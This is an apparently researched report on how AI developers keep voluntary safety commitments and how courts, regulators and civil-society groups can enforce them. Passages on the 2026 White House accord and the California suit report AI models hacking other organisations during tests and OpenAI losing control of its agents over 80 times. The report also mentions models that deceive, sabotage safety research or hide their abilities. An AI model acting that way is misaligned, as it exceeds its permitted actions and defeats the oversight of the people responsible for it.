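The coalition's claim that OpenAI removed safety from its mission as part of the restructuring is misleading as an accusation that OpenAI broke the memorandum. OpenAI did drop the word "safely" from the mission statement in a tax form covering 2024, as a scholar of non-profits describes in The Conversation (*OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*). But the memorandum protects the mission as written in the non-profit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI, found no change to that wording since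 the deal.

The coalition also contradicts itself on when OpenAI dissolved four safety teams. In the card's summary, it says OpenAI has dissolved them "since then", meaning since the restructuring. In the details below, it says the closures took place over "roughly two years", which would begin well before October 2025. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to keep any particular team.

The coalition has a reasonable worry about staffing, but it overstates the duty by writing that the Foundation must properly staff and resource the safety committee. The clause requires the company to supply what the Foundation "reasonably requires" for its mission, and does not mention the committee. If the company and the Foundation disagree, the Foundation's board decides. A breach would therefore be hard to prove unless the Foundation had asked for help and the company had refused. If the board never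 asks, the committee could be understaffed without anyone breaching the clause. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

The coalition also lists companies, including the chip maker Cerebras, that do business with OpenAI and in which OpenAI executives or directors hold stakes. The memorandum requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies but does not forbid such deals, and OpenAI's board decides which of its directors count as independent. These dealings may deserve scrutiny, but they don't by themselves show a breach.

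### One more director for the Foundation

The condition on board membership is among the easiest to check because it sets a number and a deadline. When OpenAI restructured, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so they were supposed to represent the public while also running a business for its investors.

On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher on keeping advanced AI under human control. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment came seven weeks before the 28 October deadline, although the coalition counts six.

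The wording left some doubt about who would qualify. California's text calls for "at least one current" Foundation director. OpenAI's *Our structure* says a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone, which suggests that someone already on both boards would leave the other one. Christiano was new, which does not fit that reading. But "current" could also mean serving at the deadline, Delaware's summary omits the word, and the coalition accepts that he met the requirement.

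The coalition credits OpenAI only with doing the minimum. In July the Foundation had added two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who sit on both boards and whose banks are OpenAI customers. After Christiano's appointment, nine of the eleven Foundation directors still sat on both boards and could outvote the other two. The coalition also suspects the appointment was a public-relations move, since OpenAI was being criticized over Hugging Face at the time.

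The case for appointing Christiano rests on his background. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked for a new, independent director with relevant expertise, as a sign that the Foundation took its duties seriously. Moving an existing director off the company's board would have met the deadline without adding any expertise. It would also have left eight of ten directors on both boards, only slightly better than nine of eleven.

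Christiano is not an obvious choice for good publicity either. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. However, he led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so he is not a complete outsider.

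Both sides have a point, because the condition covers who holds seats, not how much influence they have. OpenAI complied while giving up little control of the Foundation's board. The appointment could constrain OpenAI more on the safety committee, where Christiano can press for a release to be delayed, though no published record yet shows him doing so.

### What the groups gained and lacked

The groups got better terms than OpenAI first offered. Under the December 2024 plan, the non-profit would have lost control of the company and held a stake the press valued at about $30 billion. Instead, the non-profit got a stake worth about $130 billion, the power to appoint directors and a say over safety. Not For Private Gain called this a substantial improvement, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

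The civil-society groups have no part in running the agreement, however. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, receives the notices, the safety committee's contract and the invitations to meetings. Only the annual report is for the public. Bonta and OpenAI could also agree to end the memorandum without asking the groups.

The memorandum also does not let civil-society groups enforce its terms. Those terms apply "only to the Parties", and no clause lets an outside group bring a dispute to the San Francisco court. A group that wanted to sue would need standing from another source, such as the ballot measure, which would give standing to Common Sense Media.

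The groups can publish what they find and ask Bonta to act. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that in May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI urged him to revisit the deal because of evidence from Musk's trial. The memorandum may allow him to, since his promise not to object depended on OpenAI having left out no material facts. Only he can invoke that condition, and the lawsuit he filed six months later was about the Hugging Face attack.

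## How developers have kept earlier voluntary promises

A court can hear disputes about OpenAI's memorandum with California, but most public promises by AI developers have no such backing. Several groups of researchers have measured how well companies kept these promises. Because the companies made them to governments or the public, the results apply only indirectly to deals with civil-society groups. A government, unlike a charity, can respond to a broken promise by passing a law. But a charity may watch a company more closely, as Thorn did with Civitai, whereas the White House set up no system for checking the commitments it obtained in 2023.

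### Scores for the White House commitments

Seven companies accepted the White House's eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangers and share information about risks. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to run it. Finally, they promised to reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-made media, issue public reports, research risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems.

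Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Each of the 16 companies earned a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They disagreed on 117, nearly a quarter, often because the commitments were vague, and settled these in discussion with their co-authors.

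The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80.0, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple, which had signed only about five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13.3.

Even this average is slightly inflated. Eight of the companies received full credit on all four indicators about marking images and sound because they made no models that produce such media. Without those 32 points, the average would be 50 per cent.

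Some promises did much better than others:

| Promise | Companies credited, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for every area of risk listed | 2 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
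| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The highest-scoring promises demanded little. A report on what a model can do also advertises the model, and all 16 companies earned the point for taking part in a forum by belonging to a consortium run by the US government. Sharing non-public information with a government demanded more, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, by agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. How much a promise demanded doesn't explain every score, though. No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI, which Google or Microsoft could easily afford to do.

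Of the eight commitments, the companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another, but the scores of individual companies fit the lower figure. Eleven companies scored zero. The companies did next worst on rewarding outsiders for finding flaws, where the average was 34.4 per cent and eight scored zero. A company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret, but not its rewards, which attract no reports if nobody knows about them.

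The study's main limit is that it can score only what companies disclose. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that guarded its model weights well but disclosed nothing about it would have scored zero, the same as a company that left them exposed. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company disclosed something on each indicator about weights, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

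The scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnership with Thorn and NCMEC, although they note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They thus counted a company's tie to civil-society groups as evidence that it had kept a promise to the government. They did reject some of the companies' own claims. Salesforce, for instance, took credit for paying outsiders to find flaws, but they withheld the point because the company had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems.

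The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed anything, because nobody measured the companies' practices before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0 per cent and the next eight 44.6, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the highest scores went to companies that had promised what they already did. Börkey and Lévêque found similar "no regrets" measures in environmental programmes.

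### What Amazon and Google told the Brennan Center

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a non-profit law and policy institute at New York University, asked companies what they had done about each numbered commitment. It had no power to make them answer. Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon on 28 January, twelve days after the deadline. She described Amazon's testing, its work with outside researchers and its watermarks, but did not go through the numbered list. Her passage on security was mostly about protecting customers' data, so it did not provide the missing information on model weights. She made one claim specific enough to test, which was that Amazon builds invisible watermarks into the images and videos its Nova models generate.

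Google answered a day late but addressed the commitments one by one. On model weights, it said that it develops, trains and stores its models on its own infrastructure, where central security teams support its security framework. As progress on the commitment to share information, it listed signing a later voluntary agreement, the one companies made at Seoul, and contributing to guidance from the Partnership on AI.

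Amazon also mentioned its membership of the Partnership on AI. Both companies evidently thought their association with it would count in their favour. That suggests a convenor could use membership as leverage, for example by letting companies cite it only if they had filed a report that year.

### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, planned for France in February 2025, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In a safety framework, a developer explains how it will measure severe risks and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the boldest promise, which was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards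 could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself. The British government added signatories in an update on 7 February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

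The promise to publish a framework is unusually easy to check. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve frameworks published by March 2025, although xAI's was only a draft. Nvidia probably missed the February deadline, since METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still showed no framework for it in March. So a little over half of the twenty signatories met the deadline or came close.

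In December 2025 METR still listed the same twelve companies. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI still had no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* also counts those two as failures, for a total of eight out of twenty. The eight companies came from China, France, the United States, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, so no single legal or political system explains the failures. The companies seem to have faced no consequences apart from appearing on lists like METR's.

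A company could also meet the deadline, and count as a clear success on METR's list, with a framework that barely restricted it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria and gave them low scores. It found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word.

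Later versions of the frameworks describe risks in more detail but commit the companies to less. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July report card on nine developers, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue unintended goals, and models used only inside the company, and Meta explained more fully how it identifies risks. But both companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached the danger limits.

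### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

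The argument for such a condition is the hold-out problem. If one developer stops alone, the most capable models may come from competitors with weaker safeguards. On this view, an unconditional pledge could put the most careful company at a disadvantage without making anyone safer.

Suppose a new model crosses a danger threshold, and adequate safeguards will take six months to build. Under the old kind of pledge, the developer stops for six months. Under the new kind, the developer can keep going if it decides that a two-month lead over its nearest competitor is not significant. If the competitor has made the same kind of pledge, it keeps going too. Each might prefer that both stop, but neither has promised to stop first.

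In public statements in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if several well-resourced companies, including some in the United States and China, stopped together on terms that all could verify. The Future of Life Institute found that neither company defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

The institute's reviewers called the weakened pledges a "moving goalpost" and said they had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change. The critics are right that a pledge is of little use if the company can withdraw it when it starts to look burdensome. They haven't shown that a pause by Anthropic alone would have reduced the danger, which depends on what its competitors would have done. But the company could have foreseen that problem when it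 made the pledge, and the public had no way of knowing that it would last only until competition became severe.

Anthropic ended the pledge by revising its policy, so a monitor looking for breaches would have found none. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but that requirement does not by itself stop them from rewriting those frameworks.

The change is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul not to develop or deploy an excessively dangerous model. That promise, quoted above, has no exception for competition. Anthropic could answer that each company decides which risks are intolerable, and that a risk may be tolerable if competitors would create it anyway. A critic would call that an evasion, and no body exists under the Seoul commitments to settle the dispute.

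A civil-society group negotiating a pledge of this kind would need to limit the developer's freedom to revise it, as well as prohibit the developer from breaking it. Even requiring six months' notice before any change would give the group time to campaign against it.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. Keeping a promise despite such a loss is better evidence that the promise binds in practice than a high score on the White House commitments.

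However, the limits Anthropic defended were narrow, and it could not always tell whether its customer respected them. When journalists asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the system had been used. He maintained that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses, but they gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026 by revising their commitments, as happened with the pause pledge.

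### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new voluntary accord. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had recently admitted that their models had hacked other organisations during what should have been controlled tests. According to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, the document has fewer than 400 words and four substantive points. Press accounts, including Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describe these main elements:

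- Companies will have "robust internal controls" on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and will ensure that their models do not hack other systems "in unintended ways".
- Internal teams will oversee the controls.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them too.
- The company's board will provide a further level of oversight.

The accord has no stated penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", while Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, told AFP that the audit was the strongest tool in the document but would not prevent incidents. He also thought that companies could not simply ignore such a code while demands for regulation were growing. The accord raises the possibility of turning its steps into law "over time", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*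 reports that the White House was considering this. The prospect of legislation gives the companies some reason to comply, but it is too vague to put much legal pressure on them.

The first published milestones came two months later, after officials met the companies on 3 December. The White House announced that by 31 December each company would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

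The announcement did not report that any company had completed a step, so in early December there was still no evidence of compliance to assess. The dates are still an improvement on the 2023 commitments, because from 1 January a journalist or a charity can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a company that can't answer will have missed a deadline it accepted. The announced milestones do not include publishing the auditor's findings, so a company could meet every date without the public learning anything about its safety.

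### Independent trackers and their interests

The Future of Life Institute's index has the widest scope of the regular assessments. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the nine companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators as a guide. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

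The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI had received a C+ in the previous edition, and xAI a D. That edition (2025) also reported a persistent gap between the companies' published frameworks and their actual practices.

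The grades measure each company against the experts' own standard of good safety practice, and only a few of the indicators concern voluntary agreements such as Seoul, so they do not show how well a company keeps its promises. DeepSeek failed although it had never signed the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic came first in the same year that it withdrew its pause pledge. A civil-society group could use the index to decide which company to approach and what to ask for, but would need a different test to show that a company had broken a commitment.

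Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI and that several of the experts share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The institute describes itself as an independent non-profit at the front of the index but doesn't name its donors there. None of this makes the findings wrong, and anyone can compare the old and new versions of a pause pledge. This background matters more for the letter grades, because they depend on the experts' judgement and their individual components are confidential.

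Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that publish their model weights, because their customers choose their own safety controls. The objection has some merit for the indicator that measures whether users can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. It doesn't explain why Mistral had still not published the full safety framework it promised at Seoul, since publishing it would not require withdrawing any model.

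The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, claimed that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the companies showed little or no interest in the survey at first, and by 2026 more than half of them were answering it. An outside group can apparently persuade developers to answer a survey even without a contract or the right to inspect anything.

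The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, runs a narrower tracker that rates each company on the Seoul commitments. In February 2025 it concluded that companies had fallen short, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, which republished the group's announcement. The group also credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive models. Because the Midas Project measures companies against what they promised, its approach is closer to what a party to a negotiated code would need. Its ratings from early 2025 do not cover the later retreat from the pause pledges.

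All these trackers depend heavily on what companies publish, and companies may be publishing less. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers' openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from new criteria and newly added companies. IBM scored 95, although METR does not credit it with a Seoul framework, so a high score does not guarantee that a company has kept all its promises.

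If disclosure is declining, companies would score lower in a repeat of the White House study even if they kept their promises as well as before. A civil-society group could avoid this problem by negotiating a right to see specific records, such as the date and result of each safety test, instead of relying on what the developer chooses to publish.

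## What courts and regulators can enforce

A tracker can report that a developer has broken a promise, but only a court or a regulator can make the developer perform or pay. Whether either can act depends more on how the company made the promise, and to whom, than on whether the promise is called voluntary. A promise may amount to a contract, or it may mislead customers who relied on it. In Germany, a consumer association can obtain a signed undertaking backed by a penalty, and a California statute requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

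### When a pledge is a contract

Under American law, a pledge generally becomes a contract if its terms are definite enough for a judge to recognise a breach, each side gives or promises something in return, and both intend to be legally bound. The Paris charter probably fails this test, because a "high level" of safety has no agreed meaning and AFP described the text as non-binding. Thorn's pledge has a different weakness, because Thorn apparently promised the companies nothing comparable in return. The California deal did involve an exchange, in which Common Sense Media gave up its own ballot measure and OpenAI backed a stricter one than it had filed.

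Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, a group without a contract may still have a claim if it reasonably relied on a clear promise and lost money as a result. Suppose a group spends $2 million collecting signatures for a ballot measure, then abandons it because a developer has promised to pay for a joint one. If the developer withdraws, a court could award the group some or all of what it lost. The group would have to show that the developer made a definite promise, not just that it expressed support.

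Even a group with a sound contract may recover little in damages for a breach. Damages normally cover the claimant's own financial loss, and a children's charity loses almost no money when a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice. The charity could instead ask the judge to order the developer to keep its commitments, but judges are often reluctant to supervise long-running technical work. The parties can partly avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on a sum to be paid for each breach. American courts generally enforce such a sum if it was a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to measure, but not if it is really a punishment.

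The teenager would find the agreement harder to enforce than the charity would, because she did not sign it. California lets an outsider enforce a contract made expressly for her benefit, but only until the parties cancel it. Under a 2019 decision by the state's supreme court, she must also show that benefiting her was a motivating purpose of the contract and that letting her sue would fit the parties' aims.

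Workers in Wal-Mart's supply chain tried to enforce its supplier code in court and lost. Wal-Mart wrote the code, "Standards for Suppliers", in 1992 and made it part of its contracts with foreign suppliers. It covered pay, hours, forced labour, child labour and discrimination. Kenny's *Code or Contract* recounts that workers from China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued in Los Angeles in September 2005. They argued that Wal-Mart had promised its suppliers that it would monitor the factories, and that this promise was meant to benefit the workers.

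In *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, Judge Gould (2009), writing for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concluded that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect its suppliers' factories without taking on a duty to do so. The code said that Wal-Mart or its representative "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection", but the paragraph's heading was "Right of Inspection". Littler, a law firm, explains that Wal-Mart could inspect a factory and cancel the contract if it found violations, but it owed the supplier no inspection, so the workers had no promise to enforce. The workers' argument that Wal-Mart was jointly their employer also failed, because Wal-Mart did not control their daily work.

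Because the case ended before trial, Gould took the workers' account of the facts as true, so proof that suppliers had broken every provision of the code would not have saved this claim. The suppliers had made their promise to follow the code to Wal-Mart, which had little reason to sue them on the workers' behalf. A lawyer summarizing the case in Adams Drafting's *Wal-Mart Case Raises Issue of Categories of Contract Language* wrote that the claim failed because Wal-Mart "did not undertake to police compliance".

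The same problem could arise with an AI developer's business customers. Suppose a developer lets toy makers use its model on condition that they protect children, and reserves the right to inspect their records. If the developer never inspects them and a toy encourages a child to hurt himself, his parents could not rely on the inspection clause, though they might have other claims against the toy maker or the developer. A civil-society group could have a stronger claim if it signed the contract itself and the contract said the developer "must" inspect. As a party, the group would not need to prove that the contract was for its benefit.

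### When a broken promise misleads consumers

A consumer-protection authority can act on a promise that is not a contract. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge a company's claim if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. BBB National Programs was referring to this power when it argued that the authorities could enforce the 2023 White House commitments.

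The FTC's 2012 case against Google is the best-known example involving a code of conduct, though it is easy to overstate. After Google launched Buzz, a social network, in early 2010, the privacy group EPIC complained to the FTC. The resulting settlement prohibited Google from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required independent privacy audits for 20 years, according to EPIC's *FTC Fines Google $22.5 Million for Privacy Violations* (2012).

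Google then told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would in effect opt them out of a Google advertising cookie, a small file that tracks people across websites. The FTC alleged that Google placed advertising cookies in their browsers anyway, and Google agreed to pay $22.5 million.

Google had also said that it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose code requires members to disclose how they collect and use data. The FTC included this statement in its case, but the allegation rested on Google's commitment in the Buzz settlement not to make such misrepresentations, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The penalty was for violating that settlement, not simply for breaking an industry code. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first deceptive claim, so a developer without an earlier order against it would more likely have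 to accept new conditions, and would risk a fine only if it broke them.

EPIC could start this process but could not make the FTC enforce the Buzz settlement. Earlier in 2012, it asked a federal court to order the agency to enforce the settlement against Google's plan to combine users' data across its services, but the judge held that the decision belonged to the agency. Another non-profit, Consumer Watchdog, objected to the $22.5 million deal, but the court rejected its arguments and approved the deal that November, according to the FTC. The penalty equalled roughly four hours of Google's revenue that year, which was about $50 billion.

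Deception law also requires a company to tell the truth about its promise, but not to keep the promise. Civitai agreed to assess models before hosting them and did not do so, but Thorn's public reports described the failure, which would make it harder to argue that Civitai had hidden it. Anthropic likewise announced that it was dropping its pledge to pause. A regulator would have a stronger case against a developer that abandoned a safeguard but continued to advertise it.

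California's law on misleading claims covers much more than advertisements. In 1998, Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued Nike over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike had made many of these statements in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities, and it argued that they deserved the strong protection American law gives to political speech. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's supreme court ruled four to three that they were commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own business to potential customers. By the same reasoning, someone could sue over a developer's blog post about how it tests its models. The court did not decide whether Nike's statements were false. The parties settled in 2003, and Nike agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories.

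Kasky did not claim that Nike had harmed him, but since a 2004 ballot measure, private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property. An organisation can still meet that test. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that a doctors' association could sue the insurer Aetna because the association had diverted staff time to counter an Aetna policy it considered unlawful. Time spent on the lawsuit itself did not count.

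Four non-profits, including Public Citizen, are relying on a similar argument in a suit they filed on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups contend that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm from their systems. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work, according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, a digest of press reports. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models until safety measures catch up.

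If the court accepts that the groups have standing, civil-society groups will be able to sue developers without an attorney general's help. But the complaint mainly accuses the companies of dangerous conduct, and it relies heavily on their executives' own warnings about catastrophe. A group suing over a broken code could ask for something much narrower, such as an order to run a promised test. In either case, private plaintiffs under this law can obtain a court order or the return of money, but not damages or civil penalties.

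### The states' cases against OpenAI

Public prosecutors do not have to show that they lost anything. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack depends partly on promises the company made to the public. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI had assured people that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that these assurances were misleading because the company broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

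The possible penalties depend on how the court counts violations. California is asking for 2,500 dollars per violation from each defendant, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident counted as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe about 400,000 dollars. If the court instead counted each customer who had read a misleading assurance, and there were 100,000 of them (an invented figure), the maximum would be 500 million dollars.

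No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour, including by publishing technical and independent reports. Those reports may help OpenAI show that it has been open since July, but they don't establish whether its earlier assurances were true.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by rejecting a statement on OpenAI's web page about parental controls. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), and bases part of its case on Florida's law against deceptive practices. In September it asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit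 groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

Both states are suing over what OpenAI told the public about itself, not over commitments it negotiated with a civil-society group. A negotiated code could still be useful in such a case. If a developer had told parents that it followed a code with precise tests, a prosecutor could compare the test results with that claim.

### The European rule on codes of conduct

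The European Union has a rule specifically for companies that claim to follow a code. Under Article 6(2)(b) of its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, breaking a commitment in a code is a misleading practice if four conditions hold:

- The company has undertaken to follow the code.
- The commitment is firm, not aspirational, and somebody can verify whether the company has kept it.
- The company indicates in its dealings with consumers that the code binds it.
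- The breach is likely to lead an average consumer to make a choice about the product that she would not otherwise have made.

The Partnership on AI's requirement to publish an acceptable-use policy could meet the second condition. Its call for "best efforts" to mark images and the Paris promise of a high level of safety probably would not. The third condition makes the rule easy to avoid, because a developer that signs a code but never mentions it to customers may not be covered at all.

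The directive also bans a company from claiming to have signed a code when it has not. If the royal sources are right that nobody formally signed the Dumfries House Principles, a developer that told European customers it had signed them could be taking a risk.

Each member state decides whether a court, an authority or both will hear such cases, but competitors and organisations with a legitimate interest must have a way to bring them. A consumer association therefore has a clearer path here than EPIC had with the FTC. The usual remedy is an order to stop the practice. Since 2022, consumers harmed by an unfair practice have also had a right to remedies such as compensation or, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract.

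### Signed undertakings in Germany

German consumer associations often obtain a contract from a company without going to court. When a qualified association believes that a company has broken consumer or competition law, it sends a warning letter with a draft undertaking. If the company signs, it promises to stop the practice and to pay a penalty for each repeat. The agreement may fix the penalty or let the association set a reasonable amount, which a court can review.

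The company has a strong reason to sign an undertaking. After one violation, German courts presume a risk of another, and a promise not to repeat it normally removes that presumption only if a sufficient penalty backs it. If the company refuses to sign, the association can seek a court order, and each breach of that order can lead to a fine of up to 250,000 euros. The fine goes to the state, whereas the penalty under an undertaking normally goes to the association.

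An undertaking is an agreement between a company and a civil-society group. The group can sue on it as a party and doesn't have to prove how much money the breach cost it. The contractual penalty can be large enough to deter breaches, because German law accepts penalties that an American court might refuse to enforce.

The association has little to bargain with unless a company appears to have broken the law. It can demand that a company stop making a misleading claim, but it can't use the procedure to obtain safety tests that no law requires. Breaking a code can count as a violation, because Germany has its own version of the European rule on codes. For example, if a developer advertised a verifiable child-safety code and then ignored it, an association could demand an undertaking not to do so again. The developer could comply by following the code or by no longer advertising it.

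There is no well-known case of a frontier developer signing such an undertaking about the safety of its AI models, but undertakings are private contracts, so some may exist without publicity. The closest prominent dispute was about data. In 2025 the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia sent Meta a warning letter over its plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, then asked a court in Cologne to stop the plan. The court refused that May after a preliminary review found no violation of the law, so Meta had no legal reason to give the association an undertaking.

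### SB 53 and a developer's own framework

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets the state enforce a developer's own safety framework. It applies fully to developers that make the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, but they choose most of its content.

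Under the statute, a company can incur a penalty of up to 1 million dollars per violation, as Morrison Foerster (2025) explains, for failing to:

- publish or send a document that the law requires,
- report an incident as required,
- follow its own framework, or
- obey the ban on false or misleading statements about its risks and compliance.

Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, according to Steptoe, another law firm, but a civil-society group can only send the attorney general a complaint.

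Legislators softened SB 53 before passing it, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. They also exempted false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, according to the California State Assembly. In the hypothetical example near the start, a developer saved $50 million by skipping a safety test. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would still be $49 million better off after paying a single maximum penalty, unless it also lost customers or the state counted many violations.

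The first public allegation came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, the watchdog that also tracks the Seoul commitments, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework calls for special protections at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

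OpenAI denied any violation. It said the protections were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model had not shown such autonomy in tests. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

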